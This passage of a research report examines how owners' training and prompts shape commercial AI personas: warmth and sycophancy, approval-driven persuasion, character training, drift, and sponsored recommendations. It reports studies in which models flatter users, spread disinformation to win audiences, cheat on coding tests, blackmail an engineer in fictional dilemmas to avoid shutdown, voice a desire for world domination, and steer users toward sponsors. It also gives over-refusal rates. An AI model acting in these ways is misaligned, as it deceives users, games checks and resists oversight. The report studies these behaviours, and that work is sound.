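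Their second experiment partly supports the Oxford finding. They assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, while the other matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics and law, firm when users were looking for agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage to mathematics and general knowledge disappeared with both sets. But uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise.

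| Model | Honesty before training | After uniform warmth | After tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Matching the tone to the task worked better than uniform warmth for every model, but two were still less honest than before training. It didn't eliminate flattery either. Llama resisted agreeing with the user in 3.7% of cases before training and 9.6% afterwards. Because scores started so close to zero, this test could hardly have detected warmth making flattery worse.

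Fine-tuning a persona to sound friendlier can make it less accurate. Its owner faces that risk whether the cause is the friendliness itself, the choice of training data or both.

### Keeping the warmth without the errors

Users may not need flattery to find a persona warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Critical replies seemed least warm. Warmth ratings peaked at replies that supported the user but kept some balance and analysis, and more flattery generally didn't raise them. But when the topic was conflict in personal relationships, ratings rose again for the most flattering replies. An owner could therefore make most conversations feel warm without giving up honesty, but would still be tempted to flatter users who want someone to take their side.

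Prompts can already separate warmth from sycophancy to a large extent. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer. In one example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline but has no evidence. A sycophantic reply endorses the accusation, while a cold one points out the lack of evidence but ignores the team lead's frustration. The researchers scored sycophancy and coldness separately, using an AI judge that agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

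With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. Coldness was rare, and seven of the eight models showed it in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed to test for it. Rewarding models for user approval would push them in this direction, but the test can't show why they behave this way. Almost all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so single-question tests like those in the Oxford study would miss much of it.

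Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64% to 7% but raised its rate of cold replies from 5.5% to 42%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy fell to 25% and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 27% to 8%, and none of the four models given it became colder. The prompt was tuned against the researchers' own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The results still show that these models can be warm and considerably more honest than they are by default, though an owner can remove such a prompt as easily as add it.

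The character described in a prompt also affects how often a model agrees with users. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open models with 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, by presenting them with opinions to agree or disagree with. In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet playing a persona usually made a model less sycophantic than it was without one. Llama-3.1-8B agreed 36% of the time with no persona and 5% on average with one. The study counted agreement with opinions, many of which have no correct answer, so it is better evidence about deference than about accuracy.

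Sycophancy is harder to correct in training, and Pulipaka and colleagues write that nobody has yet established a cure for it there. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Cheung and Yang (2026) tested something close to the second idea in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They rewrote training conversations so that the user was blunt, sceptical and hard to please, while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Ordinary warmth training had made two of their four small models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training on the rewritten conversations, all four complied less often than before any training and sounded warmer. When they rewrote only the user's side, the models kept most of the safety benefit but not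 the warmth.

The experiment's results on refusals are encouraging, but they don't settle whether factual accuracy suffers. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell modestly, and Cheung and Yang didn't test whether the models agreed with false beliefs. Their example of a good reply to a request for torture instructions is warm and harmless but not candid. The model apologises, claims not to understand the request and offers to help if the user explains further.

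### Training a model to win an audience

The models in the warmth studies were not rewarded for success. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when models are. The title refers to competitive success that comes with a loss of good behaviour. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay truthful.

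For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose one message and gave reasons. El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the reasons. They then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o looked for harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

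| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% | 1.37% (+40%) |
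| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% | 5.53% (−29%) |

The figures in brackets are relative changes, which look large when the starting rate is low. Qwen's 189% rise in disinformation means about 49 false posts in 1,024 instead of 17. On a large platform, that increase would add up to a great many false posts, but more than 95% of the posts still passed. The failures were typically small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source said at least 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

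On social media, Llama's disinformation fell instead, from 7.78% to 5.53%, even as the model became more popular with its audience. Gaining popularity therefore doesn't always require more disinformation. Llama had started with a much higher rate than Qwen, which left more room for improvement.

The gains in popularity were modest. The simulated audience preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the original's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often yet barely sold better. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often.

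El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the result in the simulation. This supports the claim that such training makes a model more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show that humans reward deception, because the participants had no reason to check the descriptions against the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications that simulated ones miss.

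The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The AI judge is another weak point, because humans checked only 20 of its verdicts for each kind of harm. That is very few when the behaviour occurs in a handful of messages per hundred.

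### Why a narrow change might spread

If a seller trains a model to exaggerate about watch cases, some experiments suggest that the habit could spread to other subjects. Betley and colleagues, cited by El and Zou, trained models on a narrow set of unsafe examples and found harmful or deceptive behaviour far outside that subject. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In one case, Ibrahim and colleagues note, training on examples of insecure code was enough to produce illegal recommendations and disturbing views.

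El and Zou use the phrase "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but they tested each model only on new items from the task it had trained for, so their results don't show whether a model that learned to oversell electronics also became less honest about medicine. The warmth study comes closer to showing that the effects of training spread, because its training examples were supposed to keep the facts unchanged and the models still made more factual errors.

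*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, offers one explanation. To predict text, a model must predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to simulate them. Post-training then draws out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *The persona selection model*, describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie, which makes sense for a human character but not for a computer program.

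If this is right, a training example affects more than the behaviour it contains, because it also bears on which character would behave that way. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a model could simulate a candid adviser or a people-pleaser, and gives the people-pleaser a weight of 10%. The owner trains it on gushing replies, which the people-pleaser would write 60% of the time and the adviser 20%. Treating one such reply as evidence about the character raises the people-pleaser's weight to:

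(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

A second reply raises it to 50% and a third to 75%. People-pleasers also tend to agree with mistakes, so the model would do so more often, although none of the examples contained a mistake. Real training adjusts billions of weights and doesn't do this calculation, but the hypothesis predicts a similar result.

The same reasoning would explain emergent misalignment, since insecure code presented as help suggests a careless or malicious author. According to persona-garden-patch's reading notes, *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic applies this reasoning to a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then expressed a desire for world domination. The hypothesis remains unproven. A discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong raises the question of whether models will stay persona-like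 as companies use more reinforcement learning, which can reward behaviour that no character in the training text displayed.

Researchers can look for such characters inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that tracks a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) build on a method by Chen and colleagues for finding these vectors. For sycophancy, they prompt a model to write sycophantic replies and then replies of the opposite kind, and discard any that don't show the requested behaviour. They average the activity for each group and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the result to the model's activity while it writes makes its replies more sycophantic.

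Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at successive stages in the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and these early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. Results for a second open model, Apertus-8B, were similar. These findings fit the idea that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned. They also suggest that less attractive characters remain available after the owner has finished training the persona.

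Persona vectors give a simple way to picture how changing a model's tone could also change its values. If the directions for warmth and compliance are at an angle θ, moving a model one unit along the warmth direction also moves it cos θ units along the compliance direction. At 60 degrees that is half a unit, and at 90 degrees it is zero, so the owner can change one without the other. Cheung and Yang estimated these directions in their models and found what they call suggestive evidence that training on warm but firm conversations brought them closer to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did.

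### From experiments to commercial personas

The Oxford study shows that fine-tuning for tone can make a commercial model less accurate, because one of its five models was GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's own service. That owners' own training has the same effect is an inference. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that large companies may use more sophisticated methods, and that real users may rarely share their feelings while asking a factual question. But companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than the general ones in the study. The results probably apply best to smaller companies that build companions by fine-tuning someone else's model, much as the researchers did.

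The link from revenue to dishonesty is less direct. El and Zou demonstrated it for simulated audiences and written messages, while Meta's live test counted users' heart reactions and didn't check whether the more popular replies were true. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update as a sign that the problem has already reached real products. They may be right, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't isolate the effect of a friendlier personality from this episode.

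The explanation in terms of characters is the most speculative part. Researchers have found and used persona vectors in small open models, but they haven't shown that a commercial persona became sycophantic because its owner's training selected a different character. An owner could investigate this, even before release, by measuring whether an update had moved its model along the persona vector for sycophancy. Outsiders can't run that check on closed models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they see only the replies.

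## Whether a trained character survives further training

An owner can describe a persona's values in a system prompt. It can also train chosen traits and values into the model during post-training, which is called character training. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it with Claude's constitution. When the owner later re-tunes the model to raise engagement or cut costs, it adjusts the same weights, and some of the character may be lost.

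### How character training works

Neither company has published its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained eleven personas into each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a candid adviser devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur that hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding answers.

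The process starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The second step is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The larger model answers a set of prompts in character with the constitution in its prompt, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the small model more likely to write the in-character answers and less likely to write its own, so it learns to answer in character without instructions.

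In the last step, introspection, the small model writes its own training material. It produces 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Training on these texts adds details that are not in the constitution. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

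Models often describe their own personalities inaccurately, so Maiya and colleagues measured their behavior instead. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged from the reply which trait the first had chosen. Thousands of these choices produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each of three models. Before training, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on a "loving" constitution, the average was 0.87. A company that replaces the model underlying a persona might therefore preserve much of the persona's character by repeating the training on the new model.

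### Why it holds up better than a system prompt

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the personas drop their characters. They gave each one 500 ordinary prompts with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and respond as its real self, and used a classifier to test whether the persona could still be identified from its replies. Personas created with a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while trained personas stayed recognisable more often on average.

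A user's message can contradict a system prompt, since both are only instructions. Character training changes what the model writes when it has no instructions about character. A model trained to be sarcastic will probably answer sarcastically if a user tells it to be itself.

Introspection made the characters more durable. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the second reply. The classifier's score for recognising the persona, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after distillation alone to 0.95 after distillation and introspection for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

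Maiya and colleagues report that only the saboteur persona noticeably reduced the models' abilities. But their results show that Qwen also got more answers wrong on a test of common misconceptions after they trained it to be the candid adviser, whose constitution favours hard truths. Its score fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, a drop of about four standard errors.

These experiments tested whether users could talk a persona out of its character, so they don't show whether that character would survive further training by its owner. The method also works for any character the owner chooses. One of the eleven personas was sycophantic, and the researchers created it with the same three steps they used for the candid adviser.

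### Measuring drift with the Assistant Axis

A persona can also lose its character during a conversation without anyone asking it to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside three larger open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Their method resembles the one for finding persona vectors but compares whole characters instead of single traits.

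Researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it answered 240 questions in each of 275 assigned roles, and also when it answered in its default character. The Assistant Axis is the average activity for the default replies minus the average for the roles. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character. Reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant end, while bards, ghosts and hermits are near the other.

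Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well, but poorly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position. A practical request could therefore bring a model back towards its default. Companion apps mainly offer emotional conversations, so their personas may spend much of their time in the conditions that cause drift.

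Drift can make harmful behaviour more likely. The farther a model's first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the default. In one long conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen, by then far from its default, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

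To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the model's activity whenever it fell below that. They call this activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. Position 7 is 2 above the minimum, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Position 3 is 2 below the minimum, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so subtracting −2 times v moves the position up to 5. The correction changes only the position along the axis, so the rest of the activity, including most of what the reply is about, stays the same.

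The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Prompts that used role-play to elicit harmful replies then succeeded nearly 60% less often, and the models did no worse overall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about the AI mind with the cap in place, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's beliefs.

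All the users in these conversations were simulated, and none of the models was a leading commercial one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its Assistant character. Capping keeps the model closer to its default character, but the owner chooses that default. If an owner retrained the model to flatter people and then measured the axis again, the cap would help keep the flattering character in place.

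### Evidence that good character can last

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good traits in some conversations improves behaviour in others. They used a language model to write difficult situations in fields such as health, law and business. The situations tested 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. Each situation came with its own criteria for a good answer.

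The researchers trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a second the same way, but replaced 5% of the training data with these situations and rewarded answers that met the criteria. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It showed a statistically significant improvement on 30 tests and a statistically significant decline on three. It did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products.

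The improvement also spread between subjects. A model that received beneficial-trait training only in health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following in the same conversations improved none significantly. An owner could therefore lose the benefit by changing only how it scores replies, even if it kept the same training conversations.

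To see whether the character would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. As the previous section described, narrow training of this kind can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas. The model with beneficial-trait training still got worse at medicine, by almost as much as the comparison model. But its scores on three broader tests fell much less:

| Test | Fall in comparison model | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
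|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The comparison model in this experiment had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model harder to change. The result therefore shows that damage can stay contained, but not that beneficial-trait training contained it.

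The model given beneficial-trait training also refused more requests in everyday conversations, 2.7% compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. The rate is still low, but people tend to dislike refusals, so a commercial owner that trained on user approval would have a reason to reverse the change.

Anthropic's evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

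Training Claude on about 3 million tokens of advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

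Kutasov and colleagues then put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions that had studied the constitution kept their advantage throughout, and their behaviour continued to improve. But this later training rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution also asks for. The researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. In August 2026, Anthropic described using AI agents to correct alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

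### When later training rewards the opposite

Teaching a model about its values early can affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described.

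*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later examples could undo this effect. In the experiment, a model chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers trained the main model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of egalitarian rules, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They trained a comparison model on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

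When they later tested cases in which profit and the charter conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning, but this time the dispatcher chose profit over the charter in 164 of the examples (2%). The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

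With the conflicting examples, the model also became less likely to follow the charter as the approved ship's extra cost grew. Without them, it followed the charter at about the same rate regardless of the price difference.

Profit had no special advantage in this experiment. When the researchers first trained a model to favour profit, then trained it on data in which 2% of examples favoured the charter, its preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. So few examples could have such a large effect because the other 98% did not indicate which value should take priority. Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models with 12 billion to about 110 billion weights. They caution that their training was simpler than leading companies' training and may not represent it.

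Their models learned the charter mainly from documents. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained character more thoroughly and then rewarded the model for acting against it. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. The last two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked, because the original model had no such preferences. They trained the model on documents about the rules and on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the rules. Afterwards it almost always chose the approved cheeses and American companies.

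In one experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests. Halfway through, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the test requests, and the character-trained models to 60%. By the end, the rates were about the same. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models learned more slowly but still reached 65%. A version trained without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule.

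The character-trained models differed more in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they wrote that their rules didn't apply to the request. The original model did this before 34% of its own, and often gave no justification. The character-trained models had learned to interpret their rules more narrowly rather than forgotten them. Reminding them of the constitution did not bring their rate of harmful answers back near its earlier level.

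A second experiment rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, and character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, with rewards for good answers, did not reduce the cheating. Good behaviour in those single-turn conversations did not carry over to programming.

Some of the character survived both experiments. On short written tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After training that rewarded harmful answers, they lied barely more than before on an honesty test, while the original model lied more. Their cheese preferences mostly survived, but their preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose it.

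Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the rules, or none, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that explanations help, but Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour would extend to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues rewarded bad behaviour directly. An explanation may help a model apply a rule in situations it wasn't trained on, yet do little once training rewards breaking the rule. The evidence for this is limited, because Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model, trained it once on each constitution, and rewarded misconduct more deliberately than an ordinary owner would.

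### Reconciling the results

These studies disagree less once we compare what the later training encouraged:

| Study | What later training encouraged | What happened to the character |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Harmlessness, in line with the character | It lasted and behaviour improved |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Bad medical advice | Medical answers got worse, but other behaviour suffered less |
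| Baines and colleagues | Profit over the charter in 2% of examples | The model usually chose profit but still endorsed the charter |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Harmful answers or cheating | Models learned the rewarded misconduct but kept some good behaviour elsewhere |

Character training lasts when later training is consistent with it. When later training rewards the opposite of a trained behaviour, it overrides that behaviour, but part of the rest of the character usually remains. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more persistence because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour.

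Less is known about training that neither supports nor opposes the character, such as training to improve programming. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which such training only slightly weakened the effects of earlier training against scheming, and another in which some effects of early alignment training disappeared. An owner therefore can't assume that an unrelated update will leave the character intact.

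Another limit is how widely a character applies in the first place. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who also worked on the Assistant Axis, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgement, not an experimental result, but Anthropic has invested heavily in character training. It seems to conflict with the broad improvements that Jagadeesh and colleagues found. Both could be true if a model improves on average across many tests but still behaves badly in particular situations that its training didn't cover.

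### What this implies for commercial re-tuning

None of these experiments used an owner's revenue as the reward. The ship experiment came closest, but its profits were fictional and the model learned from examples of choices, not from real customers. Applying the results to commercial personas is therefore an inference.

Rewards based on user approval conflict with only part of a character, since a correct and considerate answer usually pleases the user too. We should expect the character to weaken where honesty disappoints the user, as in the earlier example of the flawed business plan. A persona trained on these rewards could remain polite, knowledgeable and unwilling to help with crime while becoming less willing to tell users that they are wrong. Even its refusals might weaken, since Meta found that its model of heart reactions sometimes scored correct refusals too low.

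A strong character might delay this change without preventing it. As an invented example, suppose a commercial reward favours flattery, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5. A model that starts out flattering users 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) does so more than half the time after four rounds. A character-trained model that starts at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) passes the halfway mark after ten rounds.

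Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model writes, so it could not strengthen flattery in a model that never flattered anyone. But at a rate of 2%, a model that writes four replies to each of 1,000 prompts will produce about 80 flattering ones. The calculation is also simpler than real training because it attributes the delay entirely to a low starting rate, whereas the version of gpt-oss-20b that had no rule against harm was slowed about as much as the others.

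Real commercial signals are usually weaker than the rewards in these experiments, which might protect a character for longer. Hearts on Meta AI, for example, are rare, and people give them for many reasons. But owners update popular personas repeatedly, and small changes in the same direction could accumulate. Baines and colleagues showed that a small amount of conflicting training can be enough to change a character when the rest of the training doesn't show which value should come first.

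Asking a persona about its values would be a poor way to check for such a change. The ship-dispatching model kept endorsing its charter while usually choosing profit, so a re-tuned chatbot might describe itself as honest and still flatter its users. Comparing its answers before and after an update would work better, especially if the test varied how much the honest answer would displease the user. If a persona corrects small mistakes but not the beliefs its users care about most, its honesty depends on how much approval it would lose, much as the dispatcher's choices depended on how much profit was at stake.

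An owner that wants to keep a character can reward honest answers, in every round of re-tuning, in conversations where users prefer flattery. The experiments suggest that these conversations should resemble the ones where the commercial reward applies, because separate questions about the constitution did nothing to stop cheating on programming tasks. The owner would have to accept lower approval scores in those conversations.

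## What advertising and sponsored answers do to a persona

An owner can make its persona serve advertisers with a few lines in the system prompt, without retraining the model, and can add or remove those lines in a day. The effect on the persona's character depends on what the advertiser pays for.

The owner can place a labelled advertisement beside an answer that the model writes independently. The main risks are to the user's privacy, since the owner reads the conversation to choose the ad, and to the user's trust that the ad doesn't affect the answer.

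The owner can also instruct the model to favour sponsors within its answers. The user sees the recommendation, in the same voice as the persona's other advice, but not the instruction behind it. This can compromise the persona's honesty and loyalty to the user, because the most profitable recommendation may not be the best one.

Finally, the owner could train the model to increase advertising income by rewarding replies that lead to clicks or purchases. Users would see no sign of this influence, even if they obtained the system prompt. The training could weaken any value that reduces sales, including in conversations without ads. No major owner is known to train a model this way.

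### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The ads began on 9 February for adults in the United States on the free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers, and that the company labels ads and separates them visually from the answer. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

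ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly and by the end of August was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ads at 89.

ChatGPT's answers may be independent of its ads, but the choice of ad, and therefore OpenAI's income, depends on the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) explains that the auction weights each bid by relevance. In an invented example, a hotel bids $4 a click with a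 relevance of 0.9, and an airline bids $6 with a relevance of 0.5. The hotel wins by 3.6 to 3. In a standard auction of this kind, it pays just enough per click to match the airline's score, which is 3 / 0.9, or $3.33.

In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. The user has to keep track of which of two conversational characters is speaking, which is harder than telling an answer from a banner ad.

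Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of other owners in May 2026. Microsoft places ads below the answers of its Copilot assistant and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them, but Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads in its Gemini chatbot. Meta may use conversations with its AI to choose the ads people see on its other platforms. None of these companies documents a system that lets advertisers pay to insert text into an answer.

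Anthropic went further and pledged to keep Claude free of ads. According to Qiu and Mei, the pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. Anthropic had an obvious chance to soften the pledge when it filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing shows no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers, and no sign that Anthropic intends to sell ads. This suggests that the company was still keeping its pledge, but a lack of plans is weaker than a renewed promise. The pledge also costs Anthropic relatively little while revenue from metered use and subscriptions is growing so fast. That revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

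### Nudging a persona towards sponsors

None of these owners documents letting advertisers pay to shape an answer, so the evidence of the effects comes from experiments. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study, found that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered some benchmark scores by only about 2%, so an owner that checked only its model's abilities would notice very little.

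*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whose interests 23 models served when acting as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for particular brands couldn't explain the results. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

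Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. Owners have since replaced these models, so the ranking may be out of date, but the spread shows that training affects how often a persona follows a hint from its owner.

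Many models adjusted their advice to the user's apparent wealth. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. To separate the user's interest from the owner's, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission and fitted this equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

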